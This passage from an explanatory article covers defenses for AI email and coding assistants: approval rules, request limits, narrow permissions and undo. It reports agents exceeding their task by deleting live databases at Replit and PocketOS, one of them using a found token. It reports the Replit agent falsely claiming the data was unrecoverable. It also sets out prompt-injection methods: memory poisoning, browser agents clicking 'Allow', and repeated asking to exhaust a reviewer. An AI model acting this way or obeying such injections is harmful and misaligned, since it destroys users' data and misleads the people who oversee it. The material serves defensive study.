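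A program can be stricter when a request for information comes from outside the organization. Chang and colleagues give the example of an email that asks for "the IPO details", meaning the plans for a company's sale of shares. This may be a legitimate request if it comes from a colleague, but an attack if it comes from anyone else. But the rule doesn't stop a malicious colleague or an outsider who has taken over a colleague's account.

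#### A harmful action that counts as safe

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) examined 2,158 recorded runs of agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, to find which tool calls various rules would have paused. They could identify the action responsible in 29 of the runs where an attack succeeded. A rule that lets the agent read freely but requires approval for any change would have paused 18 of these actions. The other 11 depended on visits to web pages, which the rule counts as reading.

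A stricter rule also required confirmation before any call that could send data to an unlisted destination once the agent had read something. It would have paused all 29, and over 1,209 ordinary runs it would have led to only nine more confirmation requests than the simpler rule (1,904 instead of 1,895). The gain seems well worth the extra requests, though Waghmare and Sufi had to leave out 18 successful attacks that they couldn't trace to one action.

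Saving a note can also look safe. Many assistants keep a memory between conversations, and the ninth email might tell this one to remember a new bank account for the supplier. The instruction has no effect until weeks later, when the user asks for help with a payment. By then, as Chang and colleagues point out, the assistant may treat it as trusted guidance even though it came from a stranger. Tracking untrusted content within one session doesn't prevent this, so the program has to store the "untrusted" mark with the note or ask the user before saving it.

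#### Nobody there to ask

If the user schedules her mail summary for six in the morning, nobody is there to answer a confirmation request. Unless the program holds the contract until she wakes up, that session has no confirmation step, and she will see any warning banner only after the program has acted.

An agent that controls a browser may answer requests meant for its owner, because many websites ask for consent on a page with an "Allow" button that the agent can click. In *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026), text injected into web pages made browser agents authorize access that the user's task did not mention. Agents that overstep their task without any injected text also do more damage when nobody is watching. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished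 season of television.

#### Asking until someone says yes

A manipulated assistant that receives a refusal can try again with a different recipient, file name or explanation. Suppose the user catches each harmful request with probability *h*, and that her decisions are independent of each other. She refuses two requests with probability *h* × *h*, and all *n* requests with probability *hⁿ*. The chance that she approves at least one is therefore

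1 − *hⁿ*

If a reviewer catches 90% of harmful requests, an attacker who makes ten has about a 65% chance of getting at least one approved, because the chance that the reviewer catches all ten is 0.9^10, or about 0.35.

| Share of harmful requests caught | 1 request | 3 requests | 10 requests | 50 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 3% | 10% | 39% |
| 90% | 10% | 27% | 65% | 99% |
| 60% | 40% | 78% | 99% | Over 99% |

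To keep the chance of approving at least one of ten malicious requests below 5%, a reviewer would have to catch about 99.5% of such requests. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6%, and a reviewer with that rate would miss a single request about 86% of the time.

Real decisions aren't independent. Someone who has just refused to forward a contract will probably recognize the same request a minute later, so the true risk is lower than the formula gives. An attacker can reduce this effect by changing the request or spacing the attempts out among harmless requests. Fatigue also makes people more likely to approve a harmful request.

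### A simulated attacker who keeps asking

Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, simulated this contest between an attacker, a set of rules and a human reviewer. Their agent had thirteen tasks and twelve tools for uses such as email, files, web requests and industrial equipment. The tools, the rules and the attacker's search for variants were working code, but formulas simulated the reviewer and, in most experiments, the language model.

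The harshest test used a fully compromised model, which always obeyed the attacker and tried every attack in its collection. Each unauthorized action received a score based on the tool it used. Writing a file scored 3 out of 10, sending an email 5, deleting a file 7, and sending out confidential data 10. Actions scoring 8 or more counted as "severe", so forwarding a confidential contract would be severe but deleting a file would not.

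In the versions below that include human approval, the reviewer sees every call that the rules let through and that scores 8 or more. Once the agent has read untrusted content, that threshold drops to 3.

| Protection against a fully compromised model | Severe action occurred | Any unauthorized action occurred | Average harm (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 10.00 |
| Human approval without fixed rules | 100% | 100% | 10.00 |
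| List of permitted tools | 62% | 92% | 7.08 |
| List of permitted tools and human approval | 54% | 75% | 5.92 |
| Rules tied to the task | 0% | 23% | 0.69 |
| Rules tied to the task and human approval | 0% | 9% | 0.26 |

A list of permitted tools does poorly because an agent that may send email can send it to anyone. Rules tied to the task also restrict details, such as the recipient, to what the user's request authorizes. They let through no severe actions. Most of what they did let through was false content in permitted actions, such as an untrue report. The score of 3 for a false report depends only on the tool, so it could greatly understate what a false invoice amount would cost the user.

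Human approval reduced the remaining harm from 0.69 to 0.26, but only because the reviewer also checked low-scoring actions that the agent attempted after reading outside content. Requiring approval only for actions that scored 8 or more did not reduce harm further, because the rules had already blocked all of them.

#### An assumed reviewer

Aljumaily and colleagues did not observe any reviewers. They assumed that one catches a harmful request with probability

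*h* = 0.9 × max(0.3, 1 − 0.3*L*) × 0.93*ᵏ*

where *L* is the average number of harmless requests per task, and *k* counts earlier attack attempts and earlier requests in the session. The middle term represents fatigue, and the last one the effect of repeated asking. With 0.6 harmless requests per task, this reviewer catches 74% of harmful requests at the start and 36% once *k* reaches ten.

The failure of human approval without rules doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. With both fatigue and the effect of repetition removed, severe actions still occurred in 92.6% of cases, which is about what 1 − *hⁿ* gives for 25 requests at 90%. The failure does require an attacker who can keep asking and a reviewer who never gets suspicious and shuts the assistant down.

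The task-bound rules succeeded partly because they permitted exactly what the researchers' own scoring counted as authorized. No developer will have such a perfect list for a real inbox. When each rule had only an 80% chance of being present, average harm rose to 1.62 with rules alone and to 0.80 with human approval added. Rules for email are bound to have gaps, so human approval may matter more there than the main results suggest.

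The researchers also tested the rules, without human approval, on two small open models from the Qwen2.5 family. Each model faced 156 attacks under the task-bound rules. One model proposed the attacker's call in 64% of them and the other in 84%, but the rules let through only 1.3% and 7.7% of all attacks, respectively. Every attack that got through falsified the same permitted report.

#### Limiting the number of requests

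A program can limit repeated requests by automatically refusing all but the first few. In the simulation without fixed rules, a limit of one request per session cut the rate of severe actions from 100% to 17%. The rate was 37% with a limit of two, 73% with four and 98% with eight, so a high limit has almost no effect. Combined with task-bound rules and human approval, a limit of one reduced the average harm to 0.04.

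The limit of one lowered the share of ordinary tasks completed from 99.5% to 95.4% when there were no fixed rules. The drop would be larger for an email assistant, because the simulated tasks needed an average of about 0.6 approvals, while a user clearing her inbox may want to send a dozen replies. Counting refusals instead would suit her better, because she could approve as many replies as she liked, but two refused requests would end the session.

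The count also has to carry over between sessions. If an attacker sends a new email every day and has a 17% chance of success in each session, the chance of at least one success in five independent sessions is about 61%. A program could therefore keep a count for each sender whose mail preceded a refused request, though an attacker can switch addresses.

### Two deleted databases

If all three measures fail, the damage depends on what the agent can access and whether anyone can undo what it did. The best-documented failures come from coding agents, but the same questions apply to email assistants.

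In July 2025 an agent from Replit, a platform that builds software from plain-language requests, deleted the live database of an app that the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was developing. The database held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles, according to SaaStr, Lemkin's community for software businesses. The agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters against making changes, but as with Summer Yue's inbox, these were only text for the model to read. The app also used one database for both testing and live data, so a command during development could destroy real records. Wang and colleagues trace the incident to this excessive access.

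The agent then wrote that recovery was impossible. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin tried anyway and got the data back. A user whose assistant has deleted something should therefore check the trash or the backup herself before believing what it says is lost. Replit later separated test data from live data, and it says its agent now reads the live database through a read-only copy.

The second case happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. A coding agent in Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database with one call to its hosting provider, Railway. Customers lost reservations, and some couldn't find the records of people who had arrived to collect cars, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

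Abdelwahab gives Railway's own account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. It found a token (a stored key that lets a program act for its owner) on the user's computer. Railway offers tokens for single projects, but this one gave access to the whole account, and Abdelwahab admits that Railway's design had made the broad kind easier to create.

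Anyone who deleted a database through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it. The agent used Railway's API instead, where deletion was immediate. A safeguard protects only the route it is built into, so a confirmation step in the chat window does nothing if the assistant can reach the mailbox another way.

The deletion also made the customer's backups appear to be gone. Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters, and it recovered all the data, though Abdelwahab doesn't specify which copy it used. Deletions through either route now take 48 hours to become final, and Railway also delays deleting backups.

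### Giving the assistant less to misuse

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management* describes a calendar tool that has full administrative access to a company's Google Workspace but needs only the calendar. An attacker who takes over the tool through prompt injection can reach email and files too. Developers often request broad access because they expect to need it later and because managing many narrow permissions is tedious.

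Sharma and Shah (2026), in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, propose permissions that specify which tools an agent may use, on which data, within what limits and for how long. The owner can revoke these permissions at any time. For the nine unread emails, the program could grant access to those messages for ten minutes and provide no function for sending email. If the user later wanted to reply, the program could allow replies only to people already in the conversation.

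Permissions tend to grow. Wang and colleagues note that each click on "always allow" widens an agent's access, while no product they examined has a principled way to narrow it. An expiry date would help, because access the user no longer needs would end even if she forgot about it.

An inbox needs special care because password-reset links and login codes arrive by email. An assistant that can read them and open web pages may be able to get into the user's other accounts, much as the PocketOS agent used a token it came across. An email program could hide such messages from the assistant by default. The user would lose very little, since she rarely needs the assistant to summarize them.

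Separating reading from acting is a stronger version of the same idea. Kolluri and colleagues' agent does this by keeping strangers' text away from the model that plans the work. Users can get some of this benefit by giving an assistant read-only access to their mail when they only need summaries, but this doesn't prevent false summaries or leaks through web addresses.

These limits become a nuisance when the task changes partway through, which Xiang and colleagues expect to happen often in realistic settings. For example, an assistant that finds a meeting request while reading email needs calendar access that nobody granted at the start. It can ask for that access, but the user must then use a confirmation screen to judge a request prompted by a stranger's email.

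### Time to take an action back

A sent email usually can't be recalled, but a program can delay sending it. If the assistant's emails waited in an outbox for an hour, the user could notice the forwarded contract and stop the email before it went out. The delay has to be outside the assistant's control, or a manipulated assistant could shorten it.

A delay is useful only if someone looks at the outbox. The program could use ordinary code to add a line to the summary, such as "1 email waiting to go to an address you have never used". The user still may not look in time, so a delay shouldn't replace approval for risky messages. The program could also skip the delay for replies the user has just dictated, since she is most likely to resent the wait there.

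Deletion is easier to postpone, because moving a message to the trash usually serves the user as well as destroying it. As long as the assistant cannot empty the trash, a wrong deletion is mostly an inconvenience.

The assistant must also be unable to interfere with recovery. According to a support answer in *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, Railway freezes deleted data for the 48 hours and emails the account's administrators a link to restore it. If the misbehaving assistant managed an administrator's email, it might archive that message before anyone read it. Backups need the same protection, because a copy that the assistant can change or delete with its normal access may be lost along with the original.

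### What can be undone

Waghmare and Sufi sort agents' actions into five classes: those with no effect, those the user can fully undo, those she can compensate for at a known cost, those that are hard to recover from, and those that are irreversible. The user can fully undo an action only if someone saved the earlier state, she can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change.

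| What the assistant did | Can the user undo it? |
|---|---|
| Moved emails to the trash | Yes, until the trash is emptied |
| Deleted emails permanently | Only from a backup |
| Deleted Thursday's appointments | The entries, yes, but not a meeting she has already missed |
| Saved a false instruction to its memory | She can delete the note, but not what the assistant has done because of it |
| Gave a false amount that she then paid | Perhaps, if the bank or the recipient cooperates |
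| Forwarded the signed contract | No |

Most deletions are therefore recoverable if the program has prepared for them. Full recovery is less common across a wider range of tools. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools, of which 203 change something or send something out. They marked 115 of the 203 as irreversible and 31 as fully restorable. These are draft labels made with AI assistance. When Sufi reviewed a sample, also with AI suggestions, about half of the new ratings matched the draft labels, and most of the rest were more pessimistic.

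Undoing a mistake can also destroy good work. In one experiment, an agent changed a file, someone else then edited it, and the researchers restored the saved copy from before the agent's change. This erased the later edit in all eight cases. A method that compared the versions kept the later edit when it was in a different paragraph, and left the file unchanged when both edits affected the same line.

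The same could happen in a mailbox. If the user restored yesterday's copy of her whole calendar to recover Thursday's appointments, she would lose everything she had added since. An undo function should therefore reverse the assistant's actions one by one, which requires a log of what the assistant changed. *POLAR* (2026) describes research systems that work this way. They prepare a compensating action for each step and run these actions in reverse order when something fails.

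No compensating action can retrieve a leaked document. If the assistant shared the contract through a link, the user can disable the link, which blocks anyone who hasn't opened it yet. She can't recall an attachment once it arrives, and deleting it from her "Sent" folder only removes her record of what the stranger has. She can change any passwords it contained and warn the other party to the contract, but she needs that record to know what to warn them about.
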